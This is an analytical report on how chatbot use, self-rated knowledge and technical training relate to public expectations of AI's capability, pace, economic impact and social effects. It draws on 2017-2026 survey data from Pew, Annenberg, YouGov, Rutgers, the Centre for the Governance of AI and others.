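# How personal AI use and technical familiarity shape lay forecasts of AI progress

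## What surveys measure when they ask about familiarity and about AI's future

Lay forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions about the technology from people who are neither AI researchers nor trained forecasters. Pollsters in the United States were collecting them by 2018, several years before ChatGPT appeared. Many polls also record how often respondents use AI, how much they feel they know about it and, occasionally, what they studied. A common claim is that people who are familiar with AI expect it to improve faster and cause more change than other people do.

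The claim that people familiar with AI expect more from it may well hold for some people and some questions, but its terms are too vague to test. "Familiar" could describe a student who talks to a chatbot every evening or a database engineer who never does. "Expects more from AI" could mean that a person thinks AI is already very capable, that human-level machines are close, that many jobs will disappear, or that life will get better. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more concerned about certain risks. They also warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question.

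### Four measures of familiarity

The most direct measure of familiarity is use. The Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked adults whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". It then asked users how often they do so, with options from "almost constantly" to "less often".

Surveys of self-rated knowledge ask people how much they think they know. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked "How much do you feel you know about AI", and 14% of adults answered a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. Pollsters also often ask how much people have heard about AI, but that mostly measures exposure to news. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from June and July, 53% of people who had not used AI in the past month had still heard at least a moderate amount about it.

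Surveys measure tested knowledge with questions that have right answers. In April 2026 the polling company YouGov checked whether Americans knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots), and 34% of the general population got it right, compared with 41% of daily AI users.

The remaining measure is technical training or work. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* draws on a 2018 US survey that separated respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering from everyone else. None of those graduates could have been a chatbot user in today's sense, because ChatGPT came out only in 2022. Technical training still doesn't always go with chatbot use, since a programmer may have the degree, write software all day and rarely open a chatbot.

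Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, based on a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, is the clearest example of how far measures of familiarity can diverge. Respondents said whether they understood the basics of how AI works, then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users were 23 points more likely than all adults to say they understood the basics (82% against 59%), but their average test score was only one point higher (49% correct against 48%). Random guessing between "accurate" and "inaccurate" would average 50%. The test was short, and 12 different statements might have separated the groups better, but daily use was a very poor proxy for knowledge in this sample.

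Researchers who build tests of AI skill have also found that self-reports are an imperfect measure of it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) distinguishes people's skill from their beliefs about it, and cites a 2024 review that found 16 scales of "AI literacy", only three of which had people perform tasks. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) pools studies that used both self-reports and objective tests and finds only limited agreement between the two. It still defends using self-reports to measure subjective things such as confidence. This matters for forecasts because people who feel well informed may predict more boldly, whether or not they are well informed.

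### Who counts as a user

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Of all adults, 49% said they use chatbots, and 24% said they use them daily: 4% almost constantly, 12% several times a day and 8% about once a day. Another 10% of adults use them several times a week, and 15% use them less often.

An analyst has to draw a line somewhere in that list. With "ever" as the line, half the country are users, and someone who asked for a recipe last month lands in the same group as someone who works with a chatbot all day. With "several times a week" the group shrinks to about 34%. With "daily" it is 24%, and the other 25% of adults who use chatbots either drop out of the comparison or join the non-users. (There was no "once a week" option, so a person who uses a chatbot every Sunday is in "less often".)

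Small changes in wording also affect who counts as a user. As Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) note in *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew asked in 2024 "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and 33% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should say yes to that question but no to the later one, "Do you ever use", so the rise from 33% to 49% probably understates the growth in use.

Other pollsters get quite different totals. The research organisation NORC (2026) asked about AI in people's personal lives, and YouGov (2026) asked whether people had used AI and whether they used it regularly. The table compares these with the surveys above. Annenberg's figures come from its earlier wave, which overlapped with Pew's.

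| Survey | What counted as use | Any use | Frequent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Ever uses an AI chatbot | 49% | 24% daily |
| NORC, November 2025 | AI for personal activities | 62% | 21% daily |
| YouGov, February 2026 | Has used AI | 63% | 23% regularly |
| Rutgers, July 2026 | Has used at least one major AI tool | 72% | 27% every day |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Used or interacted with AI in the past month | about 84% | 22% almost every day |

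Across polls, the share of people with any AI use ranges from 49% to about 84%, but the share of frequent users only from 21% to 27%. Findings about daily users should therefore carry over from one poll to another better than findings about "users". Non-users in the Annenberg data are the roughly one in six people who report no contact with AI in a month. Pew's non-users are half the population, and many of them presumably read AI summaries in search results, since 60% of adults do.

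Daily use is also measured imprecisely. When Pew asked the same respondents how often they "interact with" AI, 51% chose about once a day or more, roughly double the share who use a chatbot daily. The broader verb explains some of the gap, and the answer options probably explain some too, since they started at "almost constantly" and had no "never". People's answers also change between interviews. When Annenberg interviewed mostly the same panel again in June and July, the correlation between a person's two answers about frequency of use was 0.66, and the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Daily use is unlikely to have really dropped by a quarter in four months, so part of the change is likely noise in how people answer.

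### Four kinds of expectation

Perceived ability is what a person thinks AI can do now. In one poll YouGov asked "How capable do you think AI is now" at a list of jobs, compared with people who do them professionally. AI was rated better by 42% for translating languages and 16% for driving cars. In July 2026 YouGov asked about kinds of thinking instead. For questions of factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than humans and 18% said worse, while for questions that need creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. These beliefs may not follow changes in the technology. Gallup (2026) found that in several areas more Americans than before thought AI did a task about as well as people, and fewer thought it did the task better, even though the systems had improved a great deal over the same period.

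A timeline is a predicted date for a milestone, or the probability of reaching it by a given date. The milestone in the 2018 survey was high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The Centre for the Governance of AI pooled the answers and estimated that the public saw a 50% chance of reaching it by 2026.

Two popular questions about the pace of AI don't measure people's timelines. Pew asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% said too quickly. That is a judgement about how fast AI ought to move, so a respondent who expects modest progress can still find it too fast. Quinnipiac asked whether development had been faster than people expected, and a slight majority said yes. Because the question concerns past expectations, the answers reveal little about what people expect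 now.

Expected impact is how much a person thinks AI will change society, work or their own life, for good or ill. Surveys usually ask about jobs. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans said AI will reduce the number of jobs. The question doesn't measure how large a reduction they expect, so a respondent who expects a slightly weaker job market for copywriters gives the same answer as one who expects mass unemployment.

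Outlook is whether a person expects AI's effects to be good, bad or mixed. When Pew asked adults about "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years", 16% said it would be positive, 40% negative, and 31% equally positive and negative, while 13% were not sure. A person who expects enormous gains alongside enormous losses could give the same mixed answer as a person who expects very little of either. Outlook also varies by subject. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research, but only 6% expected one on personal privacy.

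Offering a middle option changes the totals for positive and negative answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm, and 34% chose good. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the direction of the result is reliable, but the levels of optimism aren't comparable across surveys. Roser excluded opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly biased. The YouGov and Rutgers samples come from such panels.

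One person can combine the four expectations in ways that seem contradictory. A software tester might think AI already writes decent code, expect it to outdo the whole team by 2030, expect layoffs as a result, and dread it. This person is bullish about AI's ability, timeline and impact but has a pessimistic outlook. Heavy users can also fear AI. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI, compared with about half of all adults. In Pew's data, people under 30 use AI more than older adults but are also the most negative about its effect on society.

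### Disagreement about pace and disagreement about effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, presents a survey that can quantify how much the distinction between AI progress and its impact matters, at least for experts. The survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030: a capable assistant ("slow"), an effective collaborator ("moderate"), and a system that surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks ("rapid"). Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast economic outcomes such as GDP growth, both overall and assuming a given scenario came true.

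With answers of that shape, the total spread in forecasts of an outcome $Y$ splits by scenario $S$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\big)$$

The first term is the spread that remains once the level of AI progress is fixed. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing which level will arrive. Each term then splits again, into the uncertainty inside each forecaster's own head and the disagreement between forecasters. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 the four shares were:

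| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Given a level of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Across levels of AI progress | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty. The disagreement is almost all about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy, rather than how able AI will be. For labour force participation in 2050, the gap was even wider, with 39.7% for economic effects and 0.2% for AI's ability. Cunningham (2025) had argued the reverse, that people who disagree about AI's economic effects really disagree about how able AI will be.

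The economists disagreed about the pace of progress. A quarter gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The 0.3% is small because this disagreement barely moves their GDP forecasts. Median forecast growth was 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate and 3.3% in the rapid, so shifting 13 points of probability to the rapid scenario adds only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth. Forecasts varied more within the rapid scenario, where the middle half of economists ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

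Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could picture different AI systems under the same label, which would make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of those two will happen as disagreement about AI's effects. On a rough estimate from the medians, this could move a growth forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point. The middle half of overall forecasts spans a full point, so the result is less precise but still holds. The larger limit is that the respondents were 69 economists, and lay people may not divide in the same way. Even so, the result suggests caution when comparing familiar with unfamiliar respondents, because two groups could give identical timelines and still be far apart on impact.

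### What it takes to score a forecast

Testing whether people familiar with AI predict its future more accurately requires a way to score their answers. One standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Someone who makes ten predictions at 70% each is well calibrated at that level if seven come true, and overconfident if only four do.

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. The ten predictions above average 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. A second forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the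 three that did not would average 0.01. This forecaster is less well calibrated, since the "90%" events happened every time, but is far more useful because their forecasts distinguish the events that happened from those that did not.

Most poll answers can't be scored this way. A respondent who told Pew that AI will have a somewhat positive impact on society over the next 20 years gave no probability. There is also no agreed measure of "positive" and nobody to rule on it, so two people could look at the same country in 2046 and reach opposite verdicts. The answer "too quickly" is even less suited to scoring, because it is not a prediction.

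Even a dated forecast can be nearly useless for judging accuracy. In 2018, the public estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. A 50% forecast of one event gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event occurs, and someone would have to decide whether machines now beat the median human at "almost all" economically relevant tasks. Karger and colleagues addressed the problem of judgement in advance by attaching resolution criteria to their forecasting questions. For the scenarios, they asked which one a panel of experts would pick as the best match to AI in 2030. Respondents took about eight hours on average, which partly explains why ordinary polls do not do this.

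## What frequent chatbot users expect compared with non-users

Pollsters who split their results by AI use mostly ask whether AI's effects will be good. Far fewer compare how capable users and non-users think AI is now, and hardly any compare how fast the two groups expect it to improve. Some pollsters compare heavy users with people who never use AI, while others compare people who find AI helpful with people who don't, and it is easy to mistake the second comparison for the first. None of these polls can show whether using AI causes the differences in opinion, since people who already like AI may use it more.

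### Perceived ability

In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 US adult citizens, 33% said AI currently thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Respondents who said they use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate AI above humans on questions that need factual knowledge, complex reasoning or creativity. YouGov's article on the poll doesn't give percentages for these differences, so their size is unclear. The comparison also combines people who rarely use AI with those who never do.

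Politics may account for part of the difference. Republicans in the poll were more likely than Democrats to use AI and to say that AI is smarter than most of the public figures on YouGov's list. But other pollsters find almost no partisan gap in use. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 34% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month.

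Elon University has asked users of large language models whether the models are smarter than they are. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, surveyed 500 US adults in January 2025 who said they "ever use" the models, and 49% said yes. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,505 adults in May 2026, and 56% of the 1,163 users among them said yes. The rise is only just larger than the combined sampling error. Neither survey provides a comparable figure for non-users, and the question partly measures how people rate themselves. In the 2025 survey, women were more likely than men to call the models "a lot smarter" than they were (30% against 20%), although women don't use chatbots more than men do.

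One comparison in the 2025 survey comes close to a split by use. Rainie compared the 34% of users who regularly talk with a model by voice, at least several times a week, with users who never do. The regular talkers were also much heavier users overall, with 84% using the models at least several times a week, compared with 33% of those who never talked to one.

| View of the model they use most | Regular voice users | Never use voice |
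|---|---|---|
| Shows the capacity to think and reason | 79% | 51% |
| Acts as if it understands them | 82% | 53% |
| Acts as if it learns from its encounters with them | 82% | 52% |
| Satisfied with its accuracy | 75% | 56% |

With roughly 170 people in each group, the 28-point gap on thinking and reasoning has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the 79% and 51% appear to include even people who saw thinking and reasoning only "a small amount of the time", because just 39% of all users saw it more often than that. A realistic voice may also make a model seem more thoughtful without making it more able. The 19-point gap in satisfaction with accuracy is smaller but is better evidence about ability. The two groups did not differ in how satisfied they were with the completeness of the answers.

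Workers' ratings of chatbots show a similar pattern. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 employed adults from October 2024. Of those who used chatbots for work at least a few times a month, 54% said they were extremely or very helpful for working faster, compared with 25% of those who used them only rarely. For improving the quality of their work, the shares were 41% and 16%. These ratings depend on the person's job as well as the chatbot, so a roofer and a copywriter could agree about what AI can do but rate its usefulness differently.

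Frequent users notice AI's mistakes. In another YouGov survey, 63% of "avid" users were concerned about accuracy, slightly more than the 59% of all users. Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of users had abandoned a chatbot entirely because it performed poorly or inaccurately. Frequent users therefore seem to see AI as strong but unreliable, rather than simply admiring it. Most of the evidence compares heavier users with lighter ones. Only YouGov's July poll includes non-users' views of AI's ability, and YouGov did not publish that poll's percentages for each group.

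### Pace

No published poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to report estimates of the date or probability of human-level AI by how much respondents use AI. The claim that people familiar with AI expect more from it is therefore least tested on the pace of progress.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to comparing the forecasts of frequent chatbot users and non-users. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. Respondents reported how often they use AI tools and when they expected two milestones, with options ranging from "already exists" to "more than 20 years", plus "never". Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI meant systems that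 significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI, and very few thought either would never arrive.

Bryson Gillette shows these dates only for adults as a whole. The same people also answered a question about their AI use, so the data needed to compare frequent users with non-users should exist. 46% used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had used them minimally or not at all. With groups of that size, the data would probably show a difference between frequent users and the rest in the share expecting expert-level AI within, say, five years, if it were larger than about five or six points.

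The results do break down views on regulation by use, and 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, making them one of the most supportive groups. This is a policy preference rather than a forecast of when AI will advance.

Rainie's 2025 survey included a question closer to a forecast. Of the 500 users, 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that language models would surpass human intelligence "in most important ways" within a decade. The survey did not include non-users, so there is no comparison group. The answers are also hard to turn into a timeline, because "somewhat likely" could mean 30% to one person and 70% to another, and about half of these users already thought the models were smarter than themselves.

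More recently, pollsters have tended to ask what should happen with AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University gave respondents four options for what US AI companies should do. 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Like Pew's question about whether AI is advancing too quickly, this doesn't measure how soon people expect AI advances.

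People's ratings of AI's current ability may not be a good substitute for their forecasts of its progress. Those who think AI is closer to human level now might expect it to get there sooner. But a frequent user who has watched a chatbot make the same mistake for a year could rate its current ability highly and still expect slow progress, while a non-user who has only read the headlines could rate it low and expect fast progress.

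### Expected impact

The best-known result on expected impact comes from Lin and Parker's survey of workers. It counted workers as AI users if they said at least some of their work is done with AI, and 16% of the sample did. When asked how workplace AI use would affect their own job opportunities in the long run, 42% of users expected fewer, compared with 30% of non-users. On its face, this means AI users are more worried about its effect on their careers.

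Much of that gap arises because Lin and Parker counted workers who had never heard of workplace AI as non-users, although Pew did not ask those workers about job opportunities. They made up 21% of non-users, and keeping them in the denominator lowered the group's other percentages. The last column below removes them by dividing each non-user figure by 0.79.

| Expected effect on own job opportunities | AI users | All non-users | Non-users who had heard of workplace AI |
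|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 42% | 30% | about 38% |
| More | 15% | 5% | about 6% |
| Not much difference | 28% | 33% | about 42% |

After this correction, the gap on "fewer" falls from 12 points to about 4, with a margin of error of about 5, so there may be no gap. The gap on "more" remains at about 9 points. The clearest difference is now in the share who think AI won't matter much for them, which is 14 points lower among users. 57% of users expected AI to bring them either more or fewer opportunities, compared with about 44% of the non-users who had heard of workplace AI.

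The correction isn't perfect. If a pollster explained workplace AI to workers who haven't heard of it, many might say it won't make much difference, which would widen the gap on "fewer" again. But the original figure counts all of these workers as not expecting fewer opportunities, even though Pew never asked them. The corrected figure more fairly compares users and non-users who know about workplace AI.

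AI users and non-users also do different kinds of work. Lin and Parker found that 63% of users had jobs that involve data processing, compared with 42% of non-users, and that users were about twice as likely to work in information and technology. Someone who processes insurance claims may expect AI to change their career because it plausibly will, and might expect this even if they had never used AI.

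These figures are also two years old. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, while the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%. That question was about the whole country rather than the respondent's own prospects, and the published results don't separate chatbot users from non-users. Still, if non-users now expect more disruption than they did in 2024, the gap between the two groups in the share expecting no change may have narrowed.

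A later survey found no clear link between AI use and fear of losing a job. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults how worried they were that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it "once or twice" or "a few times", and heavy users had used it "many times" or "almost every day". The share who were very or somewhat worried was 26% among non-users, 27% among light users and 31% among heavy users. These shares include people who weren't working, who made up 43% of non-users but only 26% of heavy users. Among those who were working, the shares come to about 46%, 39% and 42%. Only around 110 non-users had jobs, so these differences are well within the margin of error.

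Annenberg's surveys also give a rough hint of how large an effect people expect AI to have. Respondents in both waves rated AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years on a scale from "very positive" to "very negative". If heavy users expected larger effects, they might choose the two ends of the scale more often. In June and July, 29% of heavy users did so, compared with 25% of light users and 36% of non-users. In the earlier wave, the figures were 27%, 27% and 40%. Non-users chose the ends most often both times, almost entirely because so many of them chose "very negative".

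This is weak evidence about how large an impact people expect. "Very negative" may express strong dislike more than a belief in large effects, and the scale had no option for "no impact", so people who expected none had to pick another answer. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that heavy users expect a bigger upheaval.

Users and non-users could differ a great deal in how much they expect AI to affect their personal routines. Rainie and Anderson found that 18% of adults said AI already heavily influences their daily routine, another 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% expected that it never would. These figures combine users and non-users. However, when Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots how likely they were to start within 12 months, only 5% thought it highly likely, while 40% said "not at all likely". Many non-users therefore probably expect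 chatbots to change their own habits little in the near future. This expectation partly reflects their own choice, since six in ten non-users said lack of interest was a major reason for not using chatbots. Their answers don't show how much they expect AI to change society.

### Outlook

Outlook has the best evidence, mostly because of Annenberg. Its 2026 surveys drew on a panel recruited to represent all US adults, and they separate people who use AI a little from people who use it a lot. These are the answers on AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years:

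| | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February–March** | | | | |
| Non-users | 11% | 20% | 46% | 23% |
| Light users | 15% | 31% | 47% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 23% | 38% | 34% | 5% |
| **June–July** | | | | |
| Non-users | 9% | 22% | 54% | 15% |
| Light users | 14% | 39% | 40% | 7% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 37% | 29% | 5% |

Heavy users were more positive than non-users in both waves, by 12 points in the first and 20 in the second, with a sampling error of about 7 points on these gaps. They were optimistic only relative to other respondents. In the summer, as many heavy users expected a negative impact as a positive one, and in the spring clearly more expected a negative one. Age doesn't explain the gap, because adults under 30 used AI more than those over 65 and were more negative about it, so age differences should have made heavy users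 more negative than non-users.

Most of the difference appears only with heavy use. Light users were about as negative as non-users in the first wave, and fell between non-users and heavy users in the second. Merging light and heavy users into one group shrinks the gap in negative answers from 12 points to about 5 in the first wave, and from 25 to about 19 in the second. A pollster who only asked whether people "ever use" AI could therefore easily underestimate how much use matters.

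The gap between heavy users and non-users seems to have grown between the waves. Measured as positive minus negative answers, heavy users were 24 points ahead in the spring and 45 points ahead in the summer. That 21-point increase is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 20 points. Opinion as a whole barely moved, but non-users grew from 16% of the sample to 21%. If some people became pessimistic about AI and stopped using it, their move into the non-user group would have widened the gap without anyone else changing their mind.

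Annenberg also asked about 13 specific areas, six in the summer wave and seven in the spring. Each cell in the table gives the percentage expecting a positive impact, then the percentage expecting a negative one. The last column gives heavy users' net score (positive minus negative) minus non-users' net score.

| Area (wave) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
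| Medical research (spring) | 31 / 27 | 52 / 17 | 72 / 10 | +58 |
| Education and skills (summer) | 14 / 49 | 23 / 42 | 44 / 31 | +48 |
| Government services (spring) | 12 / 40 | 17 / 33 | 36 / 24 | +40 |
| The economy (spring) | 8 / 44 | 15 / 39 | 28 / 34 | +30 |
| The environment (summer) | 8 / 54 | 14 / 47 | 21 / 46 | +21 |
| Accuracy of online news (summer) | 7 / 57 | 10 / 50 | 19 / 49 | +20 |
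| Mental health (spring) | 9 / 47 | 14 / 50 | 23 / 45 | +16 |
| Children's safety online (summer) | 9 / 66 | 10 / 63 | 13 / 55 | +15 |
| The creative arts (spring) | 17 / 41 | 18 / 46 | 29 / 41 | +12 |
| Jobs (summer) | 7 / 58 | 10 / 59 | 16 / 57 | +10 |
| Household utility costs (spring) | 8 / 34 | 12 / 39 | 18 / 38 | +6 |
| Personal privacy (summer) | 6 / 68 | 6 / 69 | 7 / 69 | 0 |
| US competition with China (spring) | 5 / 37 | 4 / 43 | 7 / 45 | −6 |

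Differences below about 15 points could be noise. That includes the last five rows of the table, and mental health and children's safety are borderline. The differences at the top of the table are larger. Heavy users were more than twice as likely as non-users to expect AI to help medical research, and three times as likely to expect it to help education or government services. The two groups were equally likely to expect AI to harm jobs and privacy.

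Frequent users may expect AI to help with learning and research because they have seen it explain things and find information. Using a chatbot tells them little about electricity prices or what companies do with their data. This explanation would fit the education result well, but it fits government services less well, since people rarely knowingly encounter AI there. A general liking for AI would not fully explain the pattern, because it should raise expectations in every area, including privacy.

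Across the 13 areas, heavy users answered positively 15 percentage points more often than non-users on average, but negatively only 6 points less often. The rest of the gap is largely due to non-users choosing "not sure" 12 points more often. Frequent use is therefore linked to seeing more benefits and having more opinions, and much less to having fewer fears. The difference in "not sure" answers can also make comparisons misleading. In the China row, heavy users look more pessimistic than non-users, but among people who gave an opinion, 62% of both groups expected a negative impact.

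An Economist/YouGov poll from 6 to 9 March 2026 also found more optimism among people who had used AI (YouGov, 2026). Overall, 16% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly positive. Among people who had used AI but didn't use it regularly, 14% did. Few people who had never used AI were positive, whether they had seen someone else use it (4%) or not (2%). In February, YouGov had found that 23% of Americans used AI regularly and another 40% had used it less often. If the groups were about the same size in March, roughly 40% of regular users must have been positive for the total to reach 16%. That is higher than Annenberg's figure for heavy users, but the two polls used different questions, panels and definitions of a frequent user.

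Among users alone, opinion can lean positive. When Rainie asked users in January 2025 how language models would affect the quality of people's daily lives over the next 10 years, 28% said more positively than negatively and 20% said the reverse. Over the same period, 62% thought major medical and scientific breakthroughs were likely, but 63% thought the models were likely to cause social isolation and 59% expected a significant net loss of jobs.

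### Trust and its relation to outlook

The strongest claim that using AI makes people more optimistic about it comes from Edelman, a public relations firm. It polled people in Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the US in fall 2025 and concluded that the more people use AI, the more they trust it. In four of the five countries, employees who said AI had helped them find solutions at work were 26 to 46 percentage points more likely to trust it than employees who said it had had no impact.

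These gaps are large, but they are between people who think AI helped them and people who think it didn't, not between users and non-users. An employee who uses AI every day and finds it useless belongs in the "no impact" group. Edelman has shown that people trust AI more when they think it has helped them, which would be true of almost any product. The article, written by an Edelman executive in charge of corporate technology, advises companies to win trust with training programmes and public demonstrations. Edelman has a commercial interest in this advice because it helps companies manage their reputations, though that doesn't make the poll numbers wrong.

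YouGov, which has less of a stake in the answer, found a gap in the same direction. In the survey that asked about accuracy, 82% of avid users trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 69% of all users. Because the 69% includes avid users, the gap between them and other users is more than 13 points. Trust has not been growing among the public as a whole, however. When YouGov surveyed 1,287 US adults in December 2025, 35% used AI at least weekly, but only 21% said their trust in AI had increased over the past year, while 25% said it had decreased. YouGov splits that question by generation instead of by use, so we can't tell whether frequent users gained trust while others lost it.

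Trust also differs from a forecast: it concerns whether someone will rely on AI's answers or actions now, while Lin and Parker asked what AI will do to people's careers. The finding that users trust AI more is therefore compatible with the finding that they fear it more, even before the correction to Pew's figures. An accountant who finds that a chatbot answers routine tax questions correctly has good reason both to trust it and to expect fewer openings for junior accountants.

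### Which expectations rise with use

People who use chatbots more tend to see AI as more capable, and the difference is probably large. Measured gaps between heavier and lighter users range from 19 to 30 points, but no published percentage compares frequent users with non-users.

Heavy users were also 12 to 20 percentage points more likely than non-users to expect AI to be good for the US, and 12 to 25 points less likely to expect it to be bad, but positive answers still never outnumbered negative ones among heavy users. The gap between the two groups was widest for medical research, education and government services, and there was no gap for privacy.

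People who use AI expect at most modestly more impact from it than non-users do. Workers who use AI were about 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to think it will change their own job opportunities, and more of them expected gains. There is no good evidence that users are more afraid of losing their jobs or expect larger effects on the country. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of users' and non-users' AI timelines.

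## What people with technical training or technology jobs expect

One published survey, from 2018, compares timelines by technical degree. People with degrees in computer science or engineering thought human-level machines were less likely to arrive soon than other people did, which contradicts the common claim. Most of the newer evidence is about different people or different questions.

"Technical people" can refer to several groups, and there is little reason to assume that they all expect the same things from AI. The term can mean AI researchers, who aren't lay forecasters. It can also mean software developers and other technology workers, who know how software is built and often use AI all day, but have mostly never trained a model. And it can mean lay people with a technical degree, such as a civil engineer, or a music teacher who studied computing in 1985.

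### Forecasts by technical degree in 2018

The Centre for the Governance of AI asked 2,000 US adults how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks) would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The tasks included asking subtle common-sense questions, as travel agents do, but not work that law or culture reserves for humans, such as jury service. Among the respondents, 195 had a computer science or engineering degree.

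| Date | Group | 25th percentile | Median | Mean | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | Technical degree | 30% | 50% | 48% | 70% |
| By 2028 | Everyone else | 30% | 54% | 55% | 70% |
| By 2038 | Technical degree | 50% | 70% | 67% | 88% |
| By 2038 | Everyone else | 50% | 70% | 71% | 88% |
| By 2068 | Technical degree | 50% | 73% | 69% | 97% |
| By 2068 | Everyone else | 70% | 88% | 81% | 98% |

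The Centre gives no margin of error for the 195 graduates. Judging by the spread of the answers, the margin for the gap between the two means should be around 5 points. The 7-point gap for 2028 and the 12-point gap for 2068 are therefore probably real, while the 4-point gap for 2038 could easily be due to chance.

The means are more informative than the medians here. Nearly all the percentiles are 30, 50, 70, 88 or about 98, which suggests that respondents chose from a few ranges and that the Centre for the Governance of AI scored each range near its midpoint. The exception, 54%, is the overall mean for 2028. The Centre replaced "don't know" answers with the overall mean, so the median non-graduate for 2028 may well be someone who gave no forecast. This also pulls both groups towards the same number, so the gap between people who did give a forecast is probably a little wider than the table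 shows.

Even so, the two groups' answers overlapped a great deal, and for 2028 and 2038 the middle half covered the same range in both. The clearest difference was in the long run, where graduates on average gave a 31% chance that such machines would still not exist by 2068, compared with 19% for everyone else.

Despite their greater doubt, people with a technical degree were more likely to support developing AI. Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, which covers the same survey, reports that 56% of them did, compared with 41% of all respondents. People who had studied some computer science or done some programming were more supportive of building high-level machine intelligence, even after the Centre adjusted for sex, income and other characteristics. A technical degree was not a significant predictor of that support. The 735 people with computer science or programming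 experience, identified by a separate question, far outnumbered those with a technical degree, and at least 540 of them had no such degree.

### AI researchers and lay people before ChatGPT

The graduates' forecasts were far closer to the rest of the public's, which differed by several percentage points, than to those of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence only in 2061. The graduates' mean was already 48% for 2028, about three decades earlier.

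Some of that difference is due to the question. The researchers' definition required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder than beating the median human at almost all of them. The Centre for the Governance of AI argues that wording doesn't explain the gap, partly because a 2017 pilot survey gave similar results with another definition. But the pilot's definition was computers with the intelligence of an average human, which is no closer to the researchers' definition, so the pilot doesn't show how the public would have answered a question with an equally demanding definition.

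*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) provides better evidence because all respondents answered the same question. In January and February 2017, Walsh asked them when computers would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. He also asked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades.

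| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Occupations at risk (mean, of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
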